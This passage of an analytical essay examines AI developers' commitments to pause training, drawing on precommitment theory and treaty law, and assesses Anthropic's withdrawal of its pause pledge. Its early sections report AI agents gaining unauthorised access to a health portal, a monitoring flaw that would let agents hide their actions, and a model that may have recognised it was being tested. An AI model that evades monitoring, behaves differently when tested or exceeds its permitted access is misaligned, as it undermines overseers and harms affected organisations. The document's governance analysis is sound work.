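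The two tests used different tasks, and OpenAI had trained Astra specifically to respect security restrictions. That training may have worked better in situations like the Hugging Face incident than in others. Astra may also have recognised that OpenAI was testing it. AISI's result weakens the claim that Astra will stay within its limits on its own, which makes the classifiers and monitoring more important. It does not show that the release was a mistake, because customers use the model with the classifiers switched on.

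### How much the stops show about escalation

OpenAI delayed its largest training run and gave up a nearly finished release despite competition and heavy spending, which is evidence that AI developers don't always go ahead with their plans. In September, OpenAI presented the summer pause as an example of its commitment to slow or stop whenever continuing would pose an unacceptable safety risk.

But a pause is much easier to accept than a cancellation, because managers can still hope the training run will succeed and don't have to accept a loss or admit that they were wrong to start it. OpenAI also hadn't started the largest run when it announced the hold, so it may not have spent much on it. OpenAI gave up something it had already built only with the cancelled release and the September run. Both are better evidence against escalation than the two-week pause, though nobody outside OpenAI knows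 how much the September run had cost.

Escalation usually takes several decisions, and OpenAI restarted training twice. Axios had said in August that a temporary pause might not be enough, and the September incident suggests that it wasn't. The second restart was not necessarily escalation, since OpenAI had found and repaired specific flaws. But OpenAI had also tested its defences during the first pause, and those tests had not led it to close the gap that the model used in September, so good results from the second round should have raised its confidence less than if the first round had been reliable.

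In each case the company that wanted to continue also decided whether it was ready. METR could examine the July incident, but OpenAI initially allowed METR's investigators only two days on site. They needed more data, and OpenAI invited them back twice, according to a passage from their report in a comment on the *Brief independent investigation*. OpenAI had not yet published that technical report when it announced its new security measures on 18 August, and Fortune judged that this made it hard to tell whether the measures were adequate.

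On 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned, published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

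This finding matters for the restart because OpenAI relied partly on its monitors. If an agent can hide from a monitor, a lack of alerts is weak evidence that nothing has happened. The flaws would not undermine the decision to resume if OpenAI fixed them before 1 October. It may have done so, but only OpenAI could confirm it.

Outsiders have since become more involved. On 2 November OpenAI announced that researchers from Cathedral, a security firm, would join its staff for the next round of tests. They may well find flaws that OpenAI's own teams would miss, but finding flaws does not give them a say in whether training continues. OpenAI has also proposed that developers write safety documentation before continuing a run, but this would not give outsiders a say either unless someone independent had to approve the documentation.

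The public record probably also omits many cases. An OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian health-service portal on 18 June, according to Mediafax. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August and told the Australian government on 10 September. By late October it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. OpenAI could not have stopped work over incidents it had not yet noticed, and outsiders do not know how it responded to each one it discovered.

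Suppose developers learn 20 times in a year that a premise behind a training run has failed. They stop four times and announce it each time. They continue 16 times, and only one of these cases becomes public, because it ends in a break-in. Outsiders would see developers stopping in four of five known cases, when they had stopped in four of 20. Public cases could also understate how often developers stop, since a company may prefer to stop a run quietly rather than tell customers and investors that it had a problem. To estimate how often developers continue after a premise fails, researchers would need records of decisions to continue as well as decisions to stop.

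## Why bind oneself in advance

In the 2026 cases, the company that wanted to continue its work also decided when to stop and when to restart. A company that expects to judge badly under that kind of pressure can precommit, which means deliberately ruling out some of its later options or making them harder to take.

The usual example is Ulysses, who in the *Odyssey* wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and blocks their ears with wax. The social theorist Jon Elster built much of his work around this story. O'Leary (1987), in *The odyssey of Jon Elster*, explains that Elster's Ulysses is imperfectly rational, because he cannot trust himself to resist the song but can predict his weakness and take precautions. Fabio Paglieri's *Ulysses' will* (2012) counts such precautions as self-control but not as willpower. An AI developer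 that only resolves not to release a model with broken safeguards is relying on willpower, but it could bind itself as Ulysses did by signing a contract to pay a large penalty if it releases one.

### Guarding against oneself and influencing others

Ulysses ties himself up to guard against his own later judgment. People also bind themselves to change what others do. Elster notes in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) that people may precommit themselves against anger, but also to anger, in order to get their way. Seneca tells of Julius Caesar burning letters other Romans had sent to his enemy Pompey, so that he would never learn who had given him cause to be angry. A merchant might do the opposite and let everyone know that he sues over the smallest debt, whatever it costs him, so that people pay on time. Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) credits the economist Thomas Schelling with the pioneering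 work on commitments that influence others.

The hypothetical developer's promise to delay could serve both purposes. Its managers may have expected that a nearly finished model and an impatient sales team would make them too ready to believe a weak safeguard was good enough. They may also have wanted cautious customers to sign contracts and researchers to join. A secret promise could protect the managers from their own judgment, but it would not attract anyone. The managers most need that protection when the safeguard fails, after the promise has already persuaded the customers to sign and the researchers to join.

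Elster grew more doubtful that institutions bind themselves. The historian Jens Arup Seip had objected that politicians only ever try to bind other people. Elster thinks this is too stark, but closer to the truth about constitutions than his own earlier view. In a company, the executives who write a safety policy also bind successors who may not share their worries. A successor inherits the company's promises, just as she inherits its debts, even though she could fairly say that she never bound herself.

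### Why good plans become unattractive

A promise can become inconvenient even when nobody is weak-willed and nothing unexpected happens. Kydland and Prescott showed this for governments in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). They call a policy consistent if the government makes the best available choice in each period, taking past decisions as given and assuming it will choose the same way later. Such a policy usually produces worse results than one fixed at the start.

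In one of their examples, it would be best if nobody built houses on a flood plain, but once the houses are there, it is best for the government to protect them. Suppose the owners would gain $40 million from living there rather than elsewhere. Levees would cost taxpayers $100 million, and without them floods would do $150 million of damage to the houses.

| | Result for the owners ($ million) | Result for society ($ million) |
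|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds houses | 0 | 0 |
| Houses with levees | 40 | −60 |
| Houses without levees | −110 | −110 |

Once the houses are standing, the government should build the levees, because society would then lose $60 million instead of $110 million. The owners can foresee this, so they build the houses. If the government could bind itself to refuse protection, nobody would build, and society would avoid the $60 million loss.

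Kydland and Prescott's general argument covers two periods. Let x₁ and x₂ be what people do in each period, π₂ the government's policy in the second period, and S the welfare of society. A government that waits until the second period to choose π₂ will choose it so that:

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) = 0

A government that could fix π₂ at the start would choose it so that:

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + (∂x₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)] = 0

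The extra term measures how expecting the second-period policy changes what people do in the first period. By the second period they have already acted, so a government that decides then has no reason to consider this effect. On the flood plain, the effect is the houses that people built only because they expected levees.

The government in this example isn't short-sighted, since it considers all the future effects of its choice. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), written when the two won the Nobel prize in economics, adds that the problem does not come from reacting to unforeseen shocks either. Suppose a developer promised to delay, gained customers and staff by doing so, and now finds a delay unattractive. It can easily present this as news, even though anyone could have predicted it when the developer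 made the promise.

### The toxin puzzle

If it was rational to make a promise, is it also rational to keep it after you have received the benefit? In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines a billionaire who offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention at midnight, and if you pass, you will have the money by ten in the morning. You are then free to change your mind about drinking the toxin and keep the money.

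If you plan at midnight to collect the money and then not drink the toxin, you do not intend to drink it. The billionaire's terms also forbid arrangements that would make you drink it, such as signing an agreement to give everything you own to your least favourite political party if you don't. To win the money, you must therefore intend to do something you know you will have no reason to do when the time comes.

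Kavka thinks it is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to intend to drink the toxin when you have excellent reasons to form the intention but no reason to drink. In his view, intentions rest on reasons for acting, so you cannot form one just because having it would benefit you, any more than you can believe whatever you would like to believe.

The developer's promise to delay has a similar structure. Suppose the promise brings in customers and staff worth $300 million, and a delay would cost $200 million in sales. Making the promise and keeping it would leave the developer $100 million better off than never promising. But once it has the $300 million, it would make more money by breaking its word, and anyone who can see this has little reason to believe the promise. In practice, the risk of lawsuits, a damaged reputation and harm to users often makes a promise worth keeping anyway,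 so the puzzle matters only when that risk is too small to do so.

### The case for keeping one's word

Gauthier thinks you should drink the toxin. His main example is two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart and who would both do better harvesting together than alone. The farmer whose crops ripen first is about to retire to Florida, so once his harvest is in, he has nothing to gain by helping his neighbour. If he judges each action only by its consequences from then on, he will not help. His neighbour knows this and refuses to help him, so both harvest alone. Gauthier concludes that the farmer is reasoning badly, and should instead choose the whole course of action that would go best, including the assurance he gives his neighbour, and stick to it.

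Gauthier considers several ways to resist this conclusion. An objector might accept that the farmer has a reason to help but insist that he has a better reason not to. The farmer would then know that he won't help, so he couldn't sincerely say that he will. The objector might reply that the reason to help is stronger when the farmer gives his assurance and weaker afterwards. But the farmer can foresee that too, so he still cannot be sincere. Finally, the objector might say that the farmer should talk himself into a false but useful belief that he ought to help. Gauthier admits that this is consistent but rejects it because rational people would have to outwit their own rationality, which he thinks his own account avoids.

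The philosopher Edward McClennen defended a similar idea called resolute choice, in which a person adopts a plan and then lets it constrain later choices. His *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules* (1993) argues that people who treat rules as mere maxims have to settle for a second-best outcome. *McClennen on Resolute Choice* points out that resolute choice also requires a person to remember the earlier plan and apply it consistently. A company may find this difficult after the managers who made the plan have left.

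Gauthier's test for keeping a promise is whether you now expect to be better off keeping it than if you had never made it. Someone who offers $100 for an object he could have bought for $50 should still pay, provided the object is worth $100 to him. Someone who promises to meet a friend, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview, may break the promise if the friend would hardly mind. By this test the developer should delay, because it would still be $100 million better off than if it had never promised to.

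### Objections to Gauthier's premises

According to MacIntosh (2022), one principle behind Gauthier's argument is that it is rational to intend an action only if you can expect that doing it will be rational. Kavka holds a similar view of intentions, which is why he doubts that you can win the million. But the principle helps Gauthier only if the benefit depends on a sincere intention, and he limits his argument to such cases. Nobody can scan a company's intentions, so a developer might gain the $300 million with a promise it never meant to keep, though it would be acting dishonestly and would have to hide the plan from its own staff. Gauthier's argument gives such a developer no reason to keep its word.

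Another of the principles is that an action is rational if it results from the way of deliberating that makes a person's life go best. Gauthier concludes from this that a rational intention makes the intended action rational, which Ken Levy denies in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*. By analogy, if the billionaire paid people to believe that the earth is flat, it would be worth acquiring the belief, but the earth would still be round. Gauthier replies that beliefs are judged by whether they are true, while actions have no comparable standard outside good deliberation. A critic can answer that there is such a standard, which is whether the action improves things from then on. Each side's argument depends on its own standard for judging actions, so neither is likely to persuade the other.

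A further principle, Gauthier's test, is that it is never rational to act on an intention if doing so will leave you worse off than if you had never formed it. This principle makes some useful promises impossible. Suppose a delay would cost the developer $200 million in four cases out of five, and $600 million in the fifth because competitors are close behind. The average cost is $280 million, so a promise worth $300 million is a good bet. But in a close race, keeping the promise would leave the developer $300 million worse off than if it had never promised, so under the test it could break its word. In effect, the developer has promised to delay only if the race isn't close, and cautious customers may not pay for that.

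Gauthier once held that people in this position should follow their earlier calculation. He gave this up because it could oblige someone to continue on a course she can see is leading to disaster. He proposes judging the whole policy instead of each promise. Suppose the developer made the same promise for five models. If the first four delays each cost the usual $200 million, it would be $400 million ahead after four models. If a fifth delay in a close race then lost it a net $300 million, it would still be $100 million better off than with no policy, so it should keep its promise. If the fifth delay cost $1 billion, the policy as a whole would have lost money, and the developer could abandon it.

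Gauthier accepts that nobody can rationally and sincerely commit to something ruinous. By this reasoning, a developer that would go bankrupt after a year without a new model cannot sincerely promise to pause for as long as it takes. Its promise would be more believable if it limited the pause to a length it could survive.

The critics seem right that drinking the toxin does you no good, and Gauthier seems right that people who are willing to drink it do better. A company can often avoid the dispute by arranging a penalty for breaking its promise, which the billionaire forbids. If the developer's contract set that penalty at more than $600 million, it would make more money by delaying even in a close race. The dispute is harder to avoid when the developer has given only its word. But even Gauthier allows that someone may reasonably change their mind on finding that the situation was not as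 they thought, or that it differs significantly from what they had reasonably anticipated.

### The Sirens and the sinking ship

Ulysses expected to want his freedom when he heard the Sirens, so the crew should not untie him merely because he begs. If the ship starts to sink, they should untie him at once, because the ropes were meant to keep him alive and would now drown him. The two cases differ because he had himself tied up to withstand the song and made no plan for a shipwreck. Foresight alone doesn't explain the difference, since he must have known that ships sometimes sink.

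A commitment should therefore survive the kind of evidence it was made to withstand. It should be open to reconsideration when something its maker did not take into account means that keeping it would defeat its purpose. This applies equally to commitments to proceed. The developer may have announced a spring release to stop its engineers from polishing the model forever. An engineer who asks for another month to improve the model's prose is offering the kind of reason the date was meant to withstand. The testers who broke the classifier have found a problem the date was not meant to withstand, so the developer should be open to reconsidering the release.

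In *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay that shares its title with Elster's book, Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. They may not have to trust either, because although the wax keeps them from hearing the song, they can still see whether the ship is taking on water. They can learn little from Ulysses' shouting, since he would shout for release whether or not the ship was in danger.

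### A developer that says the race is too close

A developer that promised to pause, and now says the race is too close, seems to be facing the temptation the promise was meant to guard against. It had competitors when it made the promise. A developer gives up little by pausing when its competitors are years behind, so the promise matters most when they are close. The same issue arises in the dispute over Anthropic's withdrawal of its own pledge.

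The developer could have made an exception for close races. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that a rule can set different responses to different circumstances in advance, and an if-then commitment already does this. If the developer considered close races and left out the exception, it presumably meant to pause in them too. It may have overlooked them, but that would be surprising for a company that watches its competitors every day.

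The developer might reply that it foresaw competition but not how much would depend on the outcome. Perhaps a careless rival is months away from a model so powerful that whoever builds it will be very hard to catch. If so, a pause could make the world more dangerous, which would defeat the purpose of the promise. This is a serious argument, but a developer that simply wanted to release its model could make it too.

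Suppose safeguards fail in 100 cases, and a pause would make the world more dangerous in ten of them. The managers claim that a pause would be more dangerous in all ten, but under commercial pressure they also claim it in 60% of the other 90, which makes 54 false alarms. Their claim is then true in only ten of 64 cases, or 16%. If an independent reviewer confirms 90% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, a confirmed claim has about a 63% chance of being true. The developer should therefore want such a reviewer before it breaks its promise to pause, and outsiders should give little weight to the claim without one.

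A close race also differs from a situation where a pause would no longer prevent much harm. In the earlier example with $300 million left to spend, the developer's threshold for finishing was 66%, mainly because a failure would do $2.5 billion of harm to other people. If a competitor already sells a model that gives the same help with weapons, most of that harm may happen anyway. If a failure would add only $100 million of harm, the threshold falls to 35%.

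A close race makes waiting more expensive without reducing the harm. If the developer would lose $1 billion of business by waiting, the threshold falls from 66% to 46%, still above the developer's 36% confidence after two failed tests. But much of that business would go to competitors, so society would lose far less than $1 billion, and the threshold should fall by less.

### What promises to others add

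Kavka remarks that promising yourself to drink the toxin would help only if you were one of those strange people who never release themselves from such promises. A company that has made a promise only to itself can likewise drop it whenever its managers agree. If it has made the promise to others, only they can release the company, and they may already have acted on the promise.

For example, a researcher may have turned down another job because she believed the developer would delay an unsafe model, and a legislature may have postponed a law for the same reason. If the developer breaks its word, both are worse off than if it had never promised. This gives the developer a reason to keep its word that does not depend on who is right about the toxin puzzle. If it must break the promise, it can at least warn them early, so that the legislature has time to pass the law.

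A company can be released from some commitments more easily than others. The customers waiting for the spring model are identifiable, and most would probably accept a later date or a refund. The promise to delay protects anyone whom a weapon might kill, and no one can ask all of them to release the company from it. A government might reasonably do so on their behalf, but the company's own board could not.

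States face a similar problem with treaties. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* requires them to keep their treaties in good faith, and Article 62 sets conditions for leaving one because circumstances have changed. The parties must not have foreseen the change, and the earlier circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent. The change must radically transform the obligations that remain, and it must not result from a breach by the state that wants to leave. The Energy Charter's *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62* explains that states can invoke this rule only in exceptional circumstances.

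Article 62 is a useful analogy because it separates questions that an AI developer might otherwise treat as one, though it governs treaties, not safety frameworks, and does not bind developers. The table applies the article's conditions to four reasons a developer might give for not delaying.

| Reason for not delaying | Essential basis of the promise? | Unforeseen? | Transforms the obligation? | Result of the developer's own breach? |
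|---|---|---|---|---|
| The race is close | Unlikely, since it already had competitors | No | Probably not; the same delay costs more | Only if it sped up the race by breaking a promise |
| No competitor made the same promise | Only if its records show this | No | No | No |
| A competitor sells a model that gives the same help | Perhaps | Perhaps | No, but the delay prevents less harm | No |
| Nobody can repair the classifier, so the delay would never end | Perhaps | Perhaps | Yes | No |

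No competitor had joined the promise when the company made it, so the executive who complains that none has joined since is describing a failed forecast, not a change of circumstances. Article 48 lets a state escape a treaty because of an error, but only an error about a fact or situation that the state assumed to exist at the time. A hope about what competitors would do later doesn't qualify. If the promise depended on competitors joining, the developer should have made that a condition.

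The treaty analogy may be too strict when a competitor already sells a dangerous model. Under Article 62, the developer would probably still have to delay, even though the delay now protects few people. A treaty partner can agree to end a pointless obligation, but the public can't easily release a developer from one.

It may also be too strict because all twelve safety frameworks that METR counted contain terms for updating them. The Convention lets a state leave a treaty under the treaty's own terms, so a developer that follows its update procedure could say it has broken no promise. This is a fair reply if the developer changes the policy well before a delay is due. It is much weaker if the developer removes the delay just as the safeguards fail, because people who relied on the policy would have expected updates to improve it, not cancel it when they needed it.

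The Convention's procedural rules would be easier to copy. A state that claims a ground for leaving a treaty must notify the other parties, give its reasons, and normally allow at least three months for objections. It can also lose the right to rely on a changed circumstance if it learns the facts and then behaves as though the treaty were still in force. By analogy, a developer that has known for two years that no competitor would join, and has kept advertising its promise to recruits, should not cite the competitors' absence when the promise becomes burdensome.

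Under Article 43 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that leaves a treaty keeps any duty that international law would impose on it without the treaty. An AI developer also has duties that do not come from its promise. Even if everyone who relied on the promise released the developer from it, the developer would still have a strong reason not to sell a model that helps people make biological weapons.

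## Anthropic's withdrawn commitment to pause

Anthropic promised in September 2023 to pause work on models it could not make safe enough, and withdrew the promise in February 2026. It published its reasons and its view of which original assumptions had failed. Critics accused it of breaking its word to people who had relied on it. Nine months later, Anthropic announced that it was postponing the training of its next model anyway.

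### What the policy promised

The commitment to pause was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from a frontier developer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the 2023 policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could do catastrophic harm until the company had measures to keep the risks acceptable. The policy grouped these measures into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly blank because it could not yet tell what safeguards such models would need. If a model was about to reach the next level and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause development and deployment.

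*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes an escape clause in a footnote. Under the 2023 version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, from October 2024, was much broader and let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then also press the US government to regulate the risk.

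The policy also committed Anthropic to updating it regularly, and two updates relaxed requirements around the time the company had to meet them. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and it extended the interval between tests to six months. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3 safeguards, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. The changes were small and Anthropic made them openly, but they showed that it might loosen a requirement it found hard to meet.

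### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates the safeguards that Anthropic plans to provide whatever its rivals do from more ambitious ones that it recommends for the whole industry, such as security strong enough to stop states from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" these recommendations "unilaterally". It kept its existing ASL-3 protections and promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguards if it could do so at a similar cost.

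According to Williams and Freund, the new policy still calls for stronger safeguards, with a delay if necessary, if other companies adopt them or if Anthropic has a clear lead. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reports that pauses no longer apply if the company believes it does not lead its competitors. In April, version 3.1 added that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but any company can do that, so the addition creates no commitment.

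Williams and Freund point out that the old policy was conditional too, because its escape clause let Anthropic weaken its strong safeguards if a rival was careless, but that Anthropic now starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if its rivals are careful. The change matters most when Anthropic cannot tell what its rivals are doing. The old policy kept the strong safeguards in force in that case, whereas the new one requires Anthropic to match the industry recommendations only when it can be confident that others are doing so, or when it is well ahead.

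In return, Anthropic promised more transparency. It publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals it calls public but not binding, and a Risk Report every three to six months. If it decides to proceed partly because rivals' models already pose similar risks, the report needs approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. Williams and Freund welcome these reports but doubt that they can replace a pause. Stopping work credibly signals that a company thinks the danger is serious, and will probably attract more attention than publishing a report that calls the risk unacceptable and releasing the model anyway.

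### The hopes behind the policy

When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic listed what it had hoped the original policy would achieve and judged each hope in turn.

| What Anthropic hoped for | Its verdict in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| The policy would force Anthropic to develop safeguards | It did. Anthropic built better classifiers in order to meet ASL-3, at a reasonable cost |
| Rivals would imitate the policy | They did, with somewhat similar frameworks, and some governments went on to require such frameworks by law |
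| Reaching a threshold would help persuade others that the risk was real | This mostly failed, because nobody could say for certain whether a model had reached one |
| Governments would help with the most demanding safeguards by the time they were needed | This had not happened, and US politics had turned towards competitiveness |

Anthropic counts rivals' imitation of its framework as a success, yet it withdrew its pledge to pause mainly because of what it expected rivals to do. These positions are compatible, since a company can publish a framework and still refuse to pause under it. But nothing suggests that the original promise depended on Anthropic's hope that rivals would follow. Anthropic made the promise before any other developer had a framework, and did so partly to discipline itself, which it says worked.

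The hope that governments would help is a better candidate for a premise the promise depended on. If Anthropic would not have promised to meet the higher levels without expecting that help, then not getting it undermined the basis for that part of the promise. The lack of help did not undermine the promise for the levels Anthropic could manage by itself, and Anthropic kept those safeguards.

### Whether a lone pause does any good

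Anthropic's main argument for withdrawing the pledge is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If it stopped to work on safeguards while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research.

Suppose, for example, that each of five developers has a model that adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe, so the total is five points. If one developer pauses, the total falls to four. But the other four might become less careful, because they have less safety research to copy and no responsible competitor to keep up with. If the risk from each of them rises by more than 25%, the total exceeds five points and the pause has made the world less safe.

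The argument is stronger for a careful developer. If the company that pauses was adding only 0.4 points, its pause does harm once the others' risk rises by more than 10%. Anthropic presumably sees itself as such a company. But it had pledged to pause only when its own safeguards were inadequate, and a model without adequate safeguards might well add much more than 0.4 points. Anthropic could still be safer than its rivals while failing to meet its own standard, so its argument has some merit, but less than it would for a company with adequate safeguards.

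Williams and Freund think a pause could also have prompted others to act on the shared problem. In the example with five equal developers, if there was a 50% chance that one rival would join the pause, the remaining companies would add 3.5 points on average. Their risk would then have to rise by about 43% before the pause did more harm than good.

Nobody knows how likely rivals are to join a pause, and the events of 2026 offer only a little evidence. In August OpenAI paused some of its training without a promise from any competitor to do the same. Thirteen days after OpenAI announced this, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some training, but it had breaches of its own to deal with and may not have been following OpenAI's example.

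Anthropic also admitted in February that the situation it feared, in which it paused and its rivals didn't, "has not yet arisen", though it considered that situation likely enough to prepare for. Its argument therefore relies on a forecast, which is a weaker reason for dropping a commitment than an event would be. However, Anthropic could hardly have tested the forecast without pausing. If it had waited until a pause was due before making the argument, few people would have believed it.

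### Safeguards that one company cannot provide

Anthropic's second argument is that the strictest safeguards may be impossible without collective action. It cites a RAND report on the security of model weights, which found that protection against top-priority operations by the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily. To its credit, it declined because this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

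But the pledge was to pause if Anthropic could not provide the safeguards, so if a safeguard is impossible, we should expect a pause, possibly a very long one. Gauthier's argument suggests that a company cannot sincerely promise a pause that would ruin it. Anthropic could instead have promised to pause for up to, say, six months, and to publish its reasons if it then continued without the safeguards. That would have given governments and competitors time to respond and limited the company's possible losses.

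Williams and Freund describe three options Anthropic had: keep the pledge and pause when it applied, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it openly and add other measures. They prefer the last, because using the escape clause would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk when they added a lot. They also think Anthropic could have made more promises that do not depend on its rivals, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys very capable models. They do not discuss a time limit.

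The last argument for withdrawing the commitment is that a duty Anthropic could not meet would distort its decisions. If declaring that a model had reached a threshold meant enormous expense or a pause, the company had a reason not to declare it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, has said that it fixed design flaws like this one and was not a response to recent news. He regarded the 2023 policy as a first version and expected later versions to change it fundamentally.

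Anthropic withdrew the commitment the same week it was in a public dispute with the US Department of Defense over how the military could use its models, and the timing made some people suspicious. City AM reported the two stories together. But the dispute was about permitted uses such as autonomous weapons and surveillance, which the Responsible Scaling Policy does not govern, and nothing published so far shows a link between the dispute and the withdrawal.

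### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Many people believed the commitment was firmer than the text made it. Oliver Habryka, who runs online forums on AI safety, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, as Ulysses had himself tied. He had complained that Anthropic was breaking what he took to be an earlier promise not to advance the state of AI. The employees disputed that Anthropic had made such a promise and pointed him to the policy as an explicit commitment he should hold them to.

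Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change "broke promises that many people relied upon when making important decisions". Another critic argues that people expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, not to remove the commitment to pause.

Karnofsky accepts that there is probably some truth in this, but is surprised at how few critics have said who promised what, or who made an important decision because of a promise. The request is fair, though people rarely record why they took a job. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since supplied some indirect evidence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that the company has recruited thousands of candidates and that many joined because of "some responsible or positive practice". He asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was.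 He does not mention the pledge to pause, but it was among the best-known things that set Anthropic apart, so some of those people probably had it in mind.

Defenders of the change can point to the escape clause, since anyone who read that footnote after October 2024 knew that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival was careless. Habryka replies that the employees he spoke to never told him the commitment depended on what other companies did. Williams and Freund think the pledge was always conditional, but that Anthropic gave the impression that it was binding and "failed to correct that impression". They were less troubled than others by the pledge's removal, partly because they had never thought a pause likely.

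Habryka's more basic objection is that a company has not committed itself to pausing if it can rewrite the commitment at will. If its leaders would change the policy whenever they thought a pause unwise, their opinion decides whether the company pauses, rather than the published conditions. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about version 3.0, which he calls "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Since Anthropic can change the contents at any time, he thinks outsiders have to rely on trust.

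An Anthropic spokesperson told City AM that the company had said from the beginning that it would need to "rapidly iterate and improve the policy". This is true, and a promise can still affect what a company does even if the company has the right to revise it. Anthropic built its ASL-3 classifiers because the policy required them, when it could have rewritten the policy instead. But a pause would have been much harder on the company than ASL-3, which turned out to be manageable, and Anthropic removed the requirement to pause before it had to meet it.

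On balance, Anthropic seems to have broken a promise, though a weaker one than its harshest critics describe. Its summary of the policy called it a commitment not to train or deploy, employees repeated this to outsiders, and the company benefited from being known for it. People who heard this simple version from staff and acted on it have the strongest complaint. Someone who had studied the footnotes has less reason to feel deceived, but could still object that Anthropic never showed that the conditions for its escape clause were met.

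### Whether circumstances had changed

Breaking a promise can be justified if circumstances have changed enough. The table compares Anthropic's reasons with the conditions for leaving a treaty because of changed circumstances.

| Reason for withdrawing | Essential basis of the promise? | Unforeseen? | Transforms the obligation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals would not stop | Unlikely, since Anthropic promised before any of them had a framework | No, the escape clause dealt with careless rivals | Not yet, since the situation had not arisen |
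| Nobody could tell whether a model had reached a threshold | Yes, because a pause needs a trigger | Largely; Anthropic found thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated" | Partly, since Anthropic could still apply safeguards when in doubt, and did |
| The highest safeguards needed help from governments, which had not come | Perhaps, for the higher levels | No, since Anthropic foresaw the need and could only hope for the help | Yes, for the higher levels, because a delay might never end |

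Anthropic relies most on the argument about rivals, which is its weakest. Critics have said that the failure was foreseeable from the start, given the commercial pressures on AI companies, and the escape clause suggests that Anthropic did foresee a version of it. Karnofsky answers that political support for slowing AI to make it safe has fallen well short of what he and many others had hoped for, but under the treaty rules a disappointed hope would not release a state from its obligations.

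Ambiguous thresholds are the strongest justification for withdrawing the commitment, but they justify only part of what Anthropic did. If a developer can't tell when a condition has been met, it should look for a clearer condition or treat the uncertainty as a reason to act. Anthropic had been doing the latter. A model with inadequate safeguards is no safer to release when its abilities are hard to measure.

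Anthropic also withdrew the commitment without notice, announcing the new policy on the day it took effect. The three months' notice that a state normally gives before leaving a treaty would have been a small burden on Anthropic if, as it said, it was acting before it reached the higher levels.

Those levels may have been closer than this suggests. On 10 February, two weeks before the change, Anthropic determined that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached AI R&D-4, the point at which a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, but said that confidently ruling this out was getting harder. If a model had passed that threshold, Anthropic would have had to publish an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risk that the model pursued goals of its own. Version 3.0 removed the threshold and the obligation. Anthropic kept writing the reports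 it had already promised on the risk of sabotage by such models, but its appeal to a right to revise the policy is less convincing when the revision came so close to a threshold.

### The threshold that Anthropic reached in November

In November 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of its safety policy just before its stock-market listing, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page by 12 November. Anthropic had disclosed in a prospectus amendment, filed two days earlier, that it had met its threshold for automated AI research.

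A developer meets this threshold if AI doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities, so that one year brings what would otherwise have taken two. Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true because the policy lets Anthropic count a doubling it expects.

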